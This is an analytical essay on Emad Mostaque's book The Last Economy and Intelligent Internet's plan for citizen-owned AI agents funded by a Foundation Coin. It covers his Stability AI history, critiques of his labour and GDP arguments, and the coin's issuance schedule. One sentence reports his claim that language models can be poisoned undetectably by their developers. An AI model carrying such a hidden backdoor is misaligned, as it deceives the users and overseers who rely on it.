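# Emad Mostaque's The Last Economy and the Intelligent Internet plan for citizen-owned AI

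## Emad Mostaque, his companies and the documents that make up the plan

In August 2025 Emad Mostaque, the British founder and former chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, published *The Last Economy*, a book about what happens to an economy once machines think better and more cheaply than people. He argues that human labour will lose its economic value, a change he calls the Intelligence Inversion. In the *Introduction* hosted online by Intelligent Internet, the organisation he now runs, he estimates that societies have roughly 1,000 days (perhaps 800 or 1,200) before the change becomes irreversible. Intelligent Internet had published a companion plan a month before the book. Under this plan, every person would receive an AI agent that they own and control, and a new digital currency, the Foundation Coin, would pay for the computing.

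### From hedge funds to Stability AI

Mostaque studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and then, according to his author biography at ElevenReader, an audiobook service, spent 13 years as a hedge fund manager. He was a "macro" investor, one who bets more on whole economies and currencies than on single companies. In the book, he writes that his job was to find weaknesses in the financial system before it broke, and that he was later present as people built the technology that will break it.

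That second claim rests on Stability AI, which he co-founded in 2019, and above all on Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. The company released it in August 2022 with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can charge for each use, alter the model or cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Releasing the weights does not reveal what data the developer trained the model on, and Mostaque later came to think that gap was dangerous.

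Mostaque treats the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion as the precedent for everything he has done since. In Intelligent Internet's post announcing the book, also titled *The Last Economy*, he writes that he released the model openly to widen access, and that the new project extends the same principle from pictures to the whole economy. He says Stability's models have been downloaded more than 300 million times.

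Researchers at two German universities, in Munich and Heidelberg, developed the model underlying Stable Diffusion, while Stability AI supplied money and computing power, according to IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque*, an entry in a crypto-focused online encyclopedia. On a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, Mostaque also recalled that the researchers had trained the original model before they joined his company. Stability's funding was still a real contribution. By his count, the company gave outside projects 20 million hours on A100s, the Nvidia chips on which most labs then trained their models.

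Stability AI announced Mostaque's resignation on 22 March 2024, according to Weights & Biases' *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns* (2024), which cites the company's blog for the date. He gave the concentration of power in AI as his reason, saying "You can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI." A few months later, he explained more fully to The Sequence, an AI newsletter, that in scaling up Stability he had copied the corporate structure of the very large companies and so had entered their arms race of giant funding rounds and competition for staff.

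Metz and Bergen (2024) gave a less flattering account in the Bloomberg report *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, describing quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures. Coatue Management, one of the largest shareholders, had written to the company calling for Mostaque to step down. Investors were also pressing management about the company's finances, and the company had held early talks about a sale. Another investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners, had urged the board in October 2023 to find a buyer. According to press estimates at the time, the company was spending about $8 million a month more than it took in.

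Mostaque's own claims were also disputed. In June 2023 Forbes, drawing on more than 30 sources, alleged that he had exaggerated his education, a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and his role in creating Stable Diffusion. In a reply on his blog, he conceded that the company had paid Amazon and some employees late, but said it had since resolved this. He also said he had skipped his graduation and later paid to have his degrees posted to him. A month after the Forbes article, his co-founder Cyrus Hodes sued, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling a 15% stake for $100 a few months before a funding round made it worth about $150 million. Mostaque and the company disputed this. Several people also told Bloomberg that he had claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government. When Metz and Bergen asked him about his resignation, he joked that he had gone back to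 being a secret agent.

These two explanations of the departure are compatible, and I suspect both are largely true. Mostaque nearly combined them when he told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not scale up language models at Stability because there was no business model for it, and that he had perhaps "over hyped" at times. A company that gives away its best product needs somebody else to pay for the chips. Venture investors paid for Stability's until they lost patience. The Foundation Coin is in large part an attempt to find another source of funding.

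The charge of exaggeration also matters for the book, because Mostaque presents the thousand-day figure as a professional estimate, based on watching AI's capability, cost and adoption as an insider. Readers who doubt his reliability need other evidence for the figure.

### Schelling AI and Intelligent Internet

Mostaque's first venture after Stability was called Schelling AI. South Africa Today's *Unleashing the power of decentralised AI* described him as its chief executive when he gave a keynote at a technology summit there in 2024. The name evidently refers to the economist Thomas Schelling and his idea of a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without talking to each other because each expects the others to find it obvious. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city, for example, might both head for the main railway station. Mostaque told The Sequence that people sometimes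 describe Bitcoin as a Schelling point, and that billions of robots and trillions of software agents will need something similar to coordinate.

Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, and each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Changing an old entry would change its block's fingerprint and break every later link, and the altered copy would no longer match the others. Strangers can therefore share one set of accounts without a bank to keep it.

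Mostaque was interested less in Bitcoin's ledger than in the hardware people had built to earn its coins. He put the Bitcoin network's energy use at 160 terawatt-hours, compared with about 350 for all the world's data centres. He reasoned that if a coin could lead people to build that much specialised computing for Bitcoin, a better-designed one might do the same for open, publicly owned AI models. Asked what Schelling AI would look like in five years, he described an open, communally owned and governed system that offers "universal basic intelligence to everyone".

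He said that training a full model across scattered machines will always lag behind training it in one big cluster, because the machines lose time communicating. He also said closed models will always beat open ones, since a company can take any open model and add private data. He expected a few large players to keep supplying the base models while communities adapted them. That forecast is awkward for a project meant to reduce the power of large players, because everyone else would still depend on their models.

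Mostaque was presenting himself as the founder of Intelligent Internet by 25 December 2024, when The Cognitive Revolution released its interview with him. Accounts differ on whether this was a new venture or Schelling AI renamed. Prometheus Root's profile page, *Emad Mostaque*, says Intelligent Internet was "originally" Schelling AI, while IQ.wiki lists them as two separate ventures. I have found no statement from Mostaque that settles this. Intelligent Internet's X account dates from April 2024, but this is weak evidence because a renamed account keeps its creation date. The ideas did carry over: "universal basic intelligence" became "universal basic AI", the Bitcoin-like incentive stayed, and he told the podcast that he had been thinking about the project when he left Stability in March. I think he more likely renamed Schelling AI or quietly absorbed it than abandoned it.

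The podcast also shows why he chose to build something rather than campaign for regulation. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By the end of 2024 he thought it was too late to stop AI development, because the world's largest companies were committed to it and governments were afraid of falling behind.

The legal entity behind Intelligent Internet is L42 Ltd, a private company in London. CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, which republishes data from the British company register, lists it as company number 15644961, founded on 14 April 2024, about three weeks after Mostaque left Stability. The company has one director and one registered owner, who holds at least 75%. Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a critical review from a site that rates decentralised AI projects, names Mostaque as the sole director. CorpSignals does not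 name the owner, but since the company has only one director, the owner is very probably Mostaque too.

L42 is a small company that files the simplified accounts open to "micro" companies and last reported current assets of about £263,000. CorpSignals lists 15 employees for it, Own Your Mind cites an estimate of 18, and Mostaque spoke of about 26 people in December 2024. He said then that L42 had not yet done a proper funding round and might sell a coin, or equity first and a coin afterwards. Own Your Mind found no disclosed funding since, and guesses that he may be paying for the work himself.

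Mostaque therefore owns, for now, a project for communally owned AI. His answer is that somebody has to start it. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said the company would start the network and decentralise it within a few years. Each nation would decide on its own data, and a multilateral foundation might look after what everyone shares. Nothing obliges L42 to do this. At present, the licence on its software and models is the better protection, because it lets anyone copy them and carry on without the company.

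### Four documents from the summer of 2025

Intelligent Internet set out its case in four texts within about five weeks. *Symbioism*, which sets out the philosophy, appeared in July 2025. The Master Plan and the whitepaper followed on 24 July and the book on 22 August, according to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*. In the post announcing the book, which adds the economics, Mostaque describes the Master Plan as the what, the whitepaper as the how and *Symbioism* as the why.

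*Symbioism* opens by describing two paths to ruin. The preamble on *The Blog*, Intelligent Internet's news page, calls one a "Great Race" to seize a single all-powerful AI. The whitepaper calls the other Gradual Disempowerment, in which people give up their agency for comfort. The philosophy offers a "Third Path" between them. Its premise is that AI makes intellectual work almost free, so trust, coordination and verifiable truth replace capital as the scarce resources.

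Mostaque draws five working principles for the network from this philosophy. Developers must release all code, weights and data under open licences. The system may create new money only against proof of a public benefit. Admission and economic policy must follow neutral rules written into the ledger. Every person is entitled to an agent and an account, with no compulsory identity check for the core functions. Nations and communities may add their own rules without splitting the network. These principles are thin as ethics because they offer little guidance on settling conflicts, such as one between a nation's rules and a citizen's agent. They do explain the plan's design, since someone worried only about unemployment would be unlikely to start with a ledger.

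The Master Plan is a single page. Mostaque, in *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, lays out four steps:

1. Build "a Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", a currency in which every new coin is a receipt for useful AI work.
2. Use that currency to give every human being AI agents that they own and command.
3. Connect people and agents through an open coordination layer, Common Ground, so that they can govern and solve problems without asking an institution's permission.
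4. Build the agents on a clean, open and auditable body of human knowledge in place of data scraped from the internet.

The title and closing summary echo the "secret master plan" that Elon Musk published for Tesla in 2006, as does Mostaque's reply to his critics. He expects three objections: that governance cannot scale, that people will game the agents and that the incumbents are too powerful. He replies that sceptics once had similar doubts about private rockets and electric cars. They did, but they also doubted many projects that failed, and the first two objections are specific enough that he should answer them directly.

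Both of them matter most at the first step, deciding which blocks go onto a ledger that nobody owns. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner adds the next block. Other systems rely on validators, operators who check each proposed block against the rules and vote on whether to accept it. Mostaque's design uses validators, with twelve planned at launch, each a large computing operator that he calls a National Champion. They would have to reject any block that lacks evidence of useful AI work. A computer can check a puzzle's solution instantly and conclusively, but it is harder to verify that a piece of AI work benefited anyone, and there is more temptation to fake the evidence.

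The fourth step addresses a worry Mostaque had raised on The Cognitive Revolution about open-weight models with closed training data. His example was Qwen, a Chinese family of models then among the most downloaded in the world. He said that nobody outside knows what went into them, and that research had shown a developer can poison a model in ways others can neither detect nor train away. According to IQ.wiki, Intelligent Internet's own medical models start from Qwen, so the problem applies to them too.

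Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* restates the four steps and turns them into an engineering design, with rules for issuing coins, duties for validators and a system for governing the network. It is the only one of the four texts that an engineer could test for errors.

*The Last Economy* is the longest and most ambitious of the documents. It has five stages: a critique of standard economics, a "new physics" of information, an economic architecture that Mostaque derives from it, a practical blueprint and a guide for the individual reader. He presents it as the first part of a unified theory, with formal proofs, empirical findings and code to follow. Some of the vocabulary changes between the whitepaper and the book. In the whitepaper, the Great Race leads to control of AI by a handful of actors. The book calls this outcome Digital Feudalism, the future that arrives if nobody changes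 course, and treats rivalry between nations as a separate future, the Great Fragmentation.

Mostaque's plan predates the book, although the book reads as if the plan follows from its economic theory. He was already describing a Bitcoin-like coin for public AI in 2024, and by that December he had a working name for its central rule, "proof of beneficial compute". The theory may still be right, but he did not need it to arrive at the plan, and someone who rejects it could still want the free AI agent.

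## The book's argument that human labour will lose its economic value

Mostaque bases his economic theory on a history of what makes societies rich. In the book's first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion*, he argues that the main source of economic value has changed four times in ten thousand years. People eventually found another kind of work after each of the first three changes, but he thinks the fourth leaves no other kind for them to move to.

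### The four inversions

Land was the main source of economic value at first, because whoever held it controlled the food supply. In the first inversion, in the eighteenth century, steam power and factories made organised labour worth more than land. In the second, machines and software became worth more than labour. Mostaque's example is Ford's River Rouge plant, which by his figures employed 100,000 people in 1930 and built more cars with 6,000 in 1990. The third began around 2000, as value moved from physical assets to networks of users. Kodak employed 170,000 people in 1998, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook paid $1 billion for it in 2012. He dates the fourth to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, intelligence had been a scarce form of labour that only humans could supply. Now companies could own it and copy it like software. In *The Last Economist*,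 Raymond Uzwyshyn restates the thesis in textbook terms, saying that intelligence is becoming the fourth and final factor of production, after land, labour and capital.

The book's history is imprecise in places. Mostaque writes that the 94,000 workers no longer employed at River Rouge found no other jobs, but later in the same chapter he says that people displaced by capital became knowledge workers. His argument depends on the second claim, because he says the fourth inversion breaks a long pattern of displaced workers moving into new work.

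Mostaque thinks human labour will lose its economic value because of what he calls the Metabolic Rift. Human workers need food, shelter and rest, so they cannot live below a certain wage. AI and robots need only electricity. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but a machine that does mental work more cheaply takes away that option. Mostaque doubts the usual suggestions for what work people might do next. For creative work, he cites an AI-generated song that topped the streaming charts, and for caring work, studies in which patients preferred AI therapists. He expects jobs training and supervising AI to be temporary, since AI systems already train other AI systems.

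### Cheap drafts and human wages

Mostaque's price example dates from early 2023, when a typical American writer earned about $35 an hour and OpenAI charged about six cents for GPT-4 to produce a 750-word draft. If the writer took an hour to produce the same draft, GPT-4 was nearly 600 times cheaper, and the weaker GPT-3.5, at about a fifth of a cent, was about 17,500 times cheaper.

The gap shrinks if someone has to check the AI's draft. If an editor on the same pay spends 20 minutes correcting it, the total is about $11.73, a third of what the writer costs, and all but six cents of that is human wages. Cheaper AI would therefore barely change the total, but a better model would lower it by reducing the time spent checking. This makes improvements in quality a greater threat to the writer than further price cuts.

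Mostaque goes further and claims that a person's economic value is negative for a growing majority of cognitive tasks. He compares the full cost of an employee, including office space, management and sick days, with an AI's fees and electricity. This comparison shows only that the employee is too expensive at the current salary. If an AI does the job for $10,000 a year, a company would still gain by hiring an equally good person for $9,000 in total.

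For the value of human labour to be negative, the person would have to make the work worse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs, describes such a case. A hypothetical company in 2030 buys an AI that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, then finds that keeping people involved slows the work and lowers its quality. That could well happen in many jobs. Where it does not, a person could still undercut the AI by working for $9,000 a year, but few people in a rich country can live on that. This is the sound part of Mostaque's point about metabolism.

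Comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the idea that better machines make people economically worthless. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary, because she cannot bill clients for the hours she spends typing. The same reasoning applies to AI as long as computing power, or compute, is scarce. Suppose an hour on a powerful computer could produce either $500 worth of drug research or ten reports, each of which would take a person an hour to write. Using the computer for one report then costs $50 in lost research, so a client would do better to hire a person at any wage below $50 an hour.

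Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, built this reasoning into a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, separates two kinds of work. Growth cannot continue without "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food. It can continue without more "supplementary" work, perhaps crafts or hospitality. As compute grows, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output approaches

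output = A × (total compute + human work measured in compute)

Here A is the output that one extra unit of compute yields. A worker's wage settles at A multiplied by the compute a machine would need to replace them at the most compute-intensive task they can do. This wage is above zero, so Restrepo concludes that AGI would not make labour redundant. People may also keep doing supplementary work, but its pay stays below this level because otherwise somebody would automate it.

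The ceiling on pay could be very low for some people. If drafting articles were the most demanding work the writer in Mostaque's example could do, and compute cost what it did in 2023, her pay would fall towards six cents a draft. She could protect her pay by finding work that machines can do only at great expense.

Restrepo also agrees with Mostaque that labour's share of income falls towards zero, because wages stop rising with output. He cites estimates that all the world's computers could recently perform about 10²¹ operations a second, against 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain, which made them equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. In the very long run, compute might reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The 10⁵⁴ figure is speculative, but labour's share would collapse long before compute reached it.

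Restrepo's most hopeful result is that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation by AGI. He argues that if a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what such workers produced before, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much to stay outside the zone. The proof fails, as he acknowledges, if production also needs other scarce things, because workers in the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land, energy or metals. He replies that AGI would help expand those supplies, and that wages and returns to land together would still rise, but workers who own no land could still lose.

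In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers start from partial automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whom Drago and Laine cite, argues that wages could even fall below subsistence as owners of land and other fixed resources take a growing share.

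Mostaque is therefore probably wrong that human labour will become worthless, at least while compute is scarce. But wages could still fall too low to live on, and that would be enough to cause most of what he fears.

### Radiologists, freelancers and the thousand days

Mostaque's example of a worker undercut by AI is the radiologist, who trains for 13 years and earns $400,000, while an AI reads scans for pennies and, he says, diagnoses many cancers more accurately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had said about a decade earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Yet the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and demand was growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

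The data company MedScout found that a shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace the people reading scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Insurance reimbursement also determines whether a tool spreads. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they must sort its true findings from the false ones. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging staff, but these are the technicians who run the scanners, so the figure is weak evidence about the doctors who interpret images.

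High pay does not guarantee that a job is safe from AI. In Restrepo's model, people who do the last tasks that machines cannot do earn a premium because everything else depends on those tasks. Their wages drop abruptly once AI can do them. Radiologists may be earning such a premium. For now, their example counts against Mostaque, who presented their obsolescence as nearly complete.

Mostaque's thousand days started with the book's release on 22 August 2025 and end around 18 May 2028. His lower estimate of 800 days ends on 31 October 2027, and his upper estimate of 1,200 days ends on 4 December 2028. Almost half of the thousand days had passed by early December 2026.

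It is less clear what should have happened by then. In *The Thousand-Day Window*, the book's introduction, Mostaque describes a deadline for "meaningful choice". In the book's glossary, *A Lexicon of Intelligent Economics*, he calls the timeline both metaphorical and practical. He makes a bolder claim in his announcement on Intelligent Internet's blog, where he writes that intelligence will become abundant in the next thousand days or so and human thought will lose value. Tom Bilyeu went further still when introducing him in an interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), and said AI would make the whole structure of the economy obsolete within that time. The blog's claim is easier to test than the introduction's deadline, because nobody can observe the moment when a change becomes irreversible.

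Recent evidence supports Mostaque's claims about AI capability. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 16 times the earlier rate.

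Businesses have moved more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 16% of employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Mostaque's claim that the largest American companies have "already figured this out" and are only waiting for AI to get a little better.

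One reason for the gap is that an agent that succeeds on 41% of projects fails on the other 59%, and someone has to check which ones failed. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, since the client has already written down what they want. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people would remain cheaper for decades for many visual tasks that computers could already do, even if automation costs halved every year. That estimate dates from 2024, and general-purpose agents may make it outdated by removing the need to build a separate system for each task.

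Low adoption could also hide an early stage of replacement. Drago and Laine expect companies to start by hiring fewer juniors and to postpone layoffs until a recession or a bad quarter, so total employment would look healthy for some time. Mostaque's dates still look too early for the economy as a whole, though far less unrealistic than they would have when the best agent managed one project in 40.

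### GDP and the proposed replacement

Mostaque expects that if AI makes intelligence abundant, governments will mistake the gain for a loss, which he calls the Abundance Trap. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what an economy produces, so a free service adds almost nothing to it. If a family stops paying a tutor $2,000 a year because a free AI teaches their child equally well, the education sector's contribution to GDP falls by $2,000 a year.

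The family can spend the $2,000 on something else, so total GDP need not fall. But the tutor has still lost an income, and measuring the economy better would not restore it. Mostaque conflates a flaw in measurement, which economists have long acknowledged, with the separate problem of who gets the gains.

He gives GDP a chapter of its own, *The Dashboard for Insanity*, and offers a substitute in *The MIND of a Civilization*. MIND stands for four kinds of capital:

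- Material capital covers usable physical resources, such as energy, infrastructure and healthy land.
- Intelligence capital is the ability to learn and solve problems.
- Network capital is trust and the connections between people.
- Diversity capital is the range of alternatives available when something fails.

Mostaque multiplies the scores for the four kinds of capital. A society that scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on the fourth has an average of 0.7, but its product is only about 0.07. One that scores 0.7 on all four has the same average and a product of 0.24. Raising the first society's weak score from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its product, while raising one of its strong scores from 0.9 to 1 would add only 11%. As an example, Mostaque argues that the Soviet Union had plenty of material and intelligence capital, but that mistrust and central planning brought the other two close to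 zero.

Multiplying the scores is a reasonable way to stop strength in one area from hiding failure in another. Since 2010, the UN's Human Development Index has also multiplied its components, using a geometric mean. Getting the scores is harder. In the appendix *The MIND Dashboard*, Mostaque lists four indicators for each capital, including the share of people who say most others can be trusted, but he gives no rule for converting them to a common scale or weighting them. He also does not specify whether higher material consumption per person should count for or against a country.

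The choice of where to set zero on each scale matters most. If zero on the trust scale is the lowest level any country reports, that country's total is zero, however rich and well educated it is. The formula also assumes that all four capitals matter equally and that a 10% fall in one does the same damage in every society. Mostaque chose his Soviet scores knowing that the Soviet Union had collapsed. A fair test would score many countries using data from, say, 1980 and check whether the product predicted how they later fared better than GDP did.

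According to the appendix's opening, a case study follows the indicators, but the online version has none. The promised proofs, findings and code would have to supply the scaling rule and a test of this kind. Mostaque wrote in the announcement that the book already shows his economics outperforming conventional approaches, and he invited readers to verify the theory with assistants like ChatGPT. These assistants can catch algebra mistakes, but their approval is poor evidence that a theory of civilisation is correct.

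### Three possible futures

In *The Three Futures*, Mostaque argues that the old economy can settle into only three stable forms. In one of these, Digital Feudalism, a few companies own the AI that runs society by 2030, and everyone else lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment just large enough to keep them "housed, fed, and subscribed". He predicts five corporate "duchies" but names only Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, leaving out OpenAI, whose chatbot started his fourth inversion.

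In the Great Fragmentation, countries that fear losing the race to AGI build their own AI in secret, and by 2028 the internet has split into American, Chinese and European versions. The third future, Human Symbiosis, gives every person a personal AI, supported by two new currencies. Mostaque hopes it will spread from small successful zones, but he considers it by far the least likely of the three.

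Mark Pesce, in *Notes on Digital Feudalism*, expects a mixture of futures. He sees some good in the first, though his optimism depends on people receiving a guaranteed income. He writes that artists have often done their best work on the dole, and that people with such an income could devote themselves to caring for others, as monks and nuns once did.

Drago and Laine question whether governments would keep investing in their citizens, and they compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on its people's work has reason to build schools and roads, because educated and healthy workers earn more. A government that relies on oil has much less reason to do so, and many oil-rich states neglect their citizens. If AI companies came to supply most tax revenue, rich democracies would face the same temptation. Parents might still want human teachers, for instance, but the state would gain little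 by paying for them.

The oil comparison also shows that neglect is avoidable. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Autocrats had ruled both countries since the 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they need to in order to stay in power. This is the most worrying part of the analogy, because AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whose loyalty rulers now have to buy. Norway is a happier precedent, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

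Mostaque assumes that his digital lords would pay their serfs. Drago and Laine give a reason the lords might stop paying, which strengthens the case for giving people some control over AI before they lose their bargaining power.

### Bardi's objections from physics

Mostaque draws heavily on physics to argue that only three futures are possible. He calls them attractor states, meaning conditions that a system tends to move towards and then stay in, and compares the transition to a supercooled liquid suddenly crystallising. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, the physical chemist Ugo Bardi admires Mostaque's account of how networks concentrate power but calls the physics "wallpaper". Showing that a system has three attractors requires a model of how it changes, and Bardi finds none in the book. He adds that complex systems under stress often overshoot and then collapse faster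 than they grew, a possibility that Mostaque's three stable outcomes leave out. Bardi's review doesn't model a collapse either, but he doesn't claim to identify every possible outcome, as Mostaque does.

Bardi also attacks the biology behind Human Symbiosis. Mostaque's model is the ancient merger in which a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy. The bacterium lost most of its genes to its host and can no longer live alone, so Bardi asks which partner would be the mitochondrion. He says the book never explains what people would contribute. Mostaque does say in the glossary that AI works out how to do things and human consciousness supplies the reason for doing them. But a cell needs its mitochondria to survive, and he gives no comparable reason why a capable AI would need human purposes.

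Bardi's most fundamental objection is that Mostaque ignores material limits, such as the supply of energy, copper and cooling water. Bardi overstates this when he calls the omission "total", because material capital is a quarter of MIND, and its indicators include the energy a society spends to obtain more energy. The criticism does hold for the labour argument, where Mostaque treats intelligence as nearly free. Scarce materials would slow the growth of compute and so protect wages for longer, but they could also lead data centres to outbid people for energy and land.

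The clearest error Bardi reports is in chapter 6, on intelligence and entropy. He quotes Mostaque as writing that a logical operation in a modern chip takes "trillions of times" less energy than one in a human brain. By Bardi's figure, a brain spends roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A trillionth of that is 10⁻²⁶ joules, about 300,000 times less than the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature).

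Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* predicts that standard chip technology will reach a ceiling of about 5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per joule, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. That would be 50 times more efficient than Bardi's figure for the brain, but it is still 20 billion times too much energy for Mostaque's claim to hold. Today's computers are far less efficient than the brain. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, estimates that a computer needs 20 megawatts for a comparable feat, a million times more power than the brain uses.

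The sentence is defensible only if "logical operation" means a deliberate step of reasoning. A person who takes one second to do a sum uses about 20 joules, and current AI chips perform very roughly a trillion operations per joule, so the gap is in the trillions. But on that reading, Mostaque is comparing chips with brains at arithmetic, which computers took over decades ago without ending the demand for human work.

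## How the Intelligent Internet is meant to give every citizen an AI

Human Symbiosis, the future Mostaque hopes for, requires everyone to have a capable AI that no company can take away. In the whitepaper he promises Universal AI, a free daily allowance of AI use for every person. The National Champions would supply it in return for new Foundation Coins.

### From a question to a coin

Suppose Brazil has a National Champion, and a woman in Recife wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. Under the rules Mostaque sets out, she first creates an account, for which she does not have to give her name. Her phone generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one for signing, and posts a fingerprint of the public one to the ledger. The account comes with an II-Agent, an open-source assistant that runs on her phone. Mostaque calls this part of the system the Personal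 layer.

The agent splits her question into smaller jobs, such as looking up each drug, and gives them to short-lived helper agents. The helpers can use a small model on the phone, a commercial model if she has paid for access, or the Champion's computers. The Champion belongs to the Culture layer, where each country keeps its own ledger under its own privacy and data rules. It answers her for free up to a daily quota, which Mostaque does not specify. She can get a larger quota by proving that she is a unique person or by lending the network her device's spare computing power.

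The Champion then issues a Proof-of-Benefit receipt, which records a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, the kind of work, a quality score, the Champion's identity and the time. Four kinds of work count at launch: answering requests, training models, cleaning up datasets and coordinating agents.

The receipt goes to the Foundation layer, a single global ledger whose software starts as a modified copy of Bitcoin's. Champions take turns proposing blocks, and each block must contain exactly one receipt. The other Champions check that the receipt's score passes the threshold for that kind of work, and some of them fetch random samples of the underlying files. Each Champion has deposited a stake, which it can lose for misconduct. Once Champions with at least two-thirds of the total stake have signed the block, it is final and creates 50 new coins.

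The goal of the fifth and final phase is one Champion per nation. Champions may share work with their neighbours, but Mostaque doesn't explain who would serve the many countries that the first twelve leave out.

### The coin schedule

The reward halves after every 210,000 blocks, so the total approaches

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million coins

This schedule is the same as Bitcoin's. Mostaque describes it as halving twice as fast, but a reward that halved after 105,000 blocks would produce only 10.5 million coins. He also promises that slightly more than 99% of the coins will exist about twelve years after launch. That takes seven halving periods, since 1 − 1/2⁷ is 99.2%. Seven periods contain 1.47 million blocks, so the network would have to add a block about every 4.3 minutes to meet that date. Bitcoin takes 28 years to reach the same percentage at ten minutes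 a block.

The time between blocks determines how fast the coins appear, but Mostaque does not fix it. Bitcoin makes its puzzle harder when blocks come too quickly, whereas in his design faster blocks bring the halvings forward. At one block a second, 99% of the coins would exist within 17 days.

Even at 4.3 minutes, half the coins would appear in the first 21 months. If the twelve founding Champions shared that half equally, each would receive 875,000 coins, about 4.2% of all that will ever exist, minus whatever the Treasury takes. Mostaque argues that a fast schedule lets broad ownership form before better hardware widens inequality, but it seems more likely to favour the earliest participants.

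The halvings are also poorly suited to funding a service that people need every day. In a July 2025 interview, Moonshots' *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption*, Mostaque estimated that AI for everyone would cost about a dollar per person per month. For eight billion people, that is $96 billion a year. The 6.1 million coins created in the first year would cover this if each sold for about $15,700. In the thirteenth year, after seven halvings, the network would create only about 48,000 coins, and each would have to sell for $2 million. At that price, all 21 million coins would be worth about $42 trillion, more than the $40 trillion that Mostaque predicted all digital assets together would reach in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*.

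Cheaper AI would lower the cost of the service, and transaction fees could cover part of it. Mostaque also expects governments to take over the funding eventually. Taxpayers would then pay to run a service launched with money from the coin.

### Culture Credits and the Treasury

Under Mostaque's plan, people would save in Foundation Coins and spend Culture Credits, which each country or community would issue for itself. Every issuer would have to hold a minimum reserve of Foundation Coins to back its credits. If the reserve fell too low, the issuer would have to raise fees, auction debt or restrict new credits.

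He has given conflicting accounts of how people would get these credits. According to the whitepaper, validators create them only against receipts for useful computing, as with Foundation Coins. On Moonshots, he said everyone would receive some simply for being human, and more for helping society. Around September 2025, he told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had not "quite figured out" this second currency.

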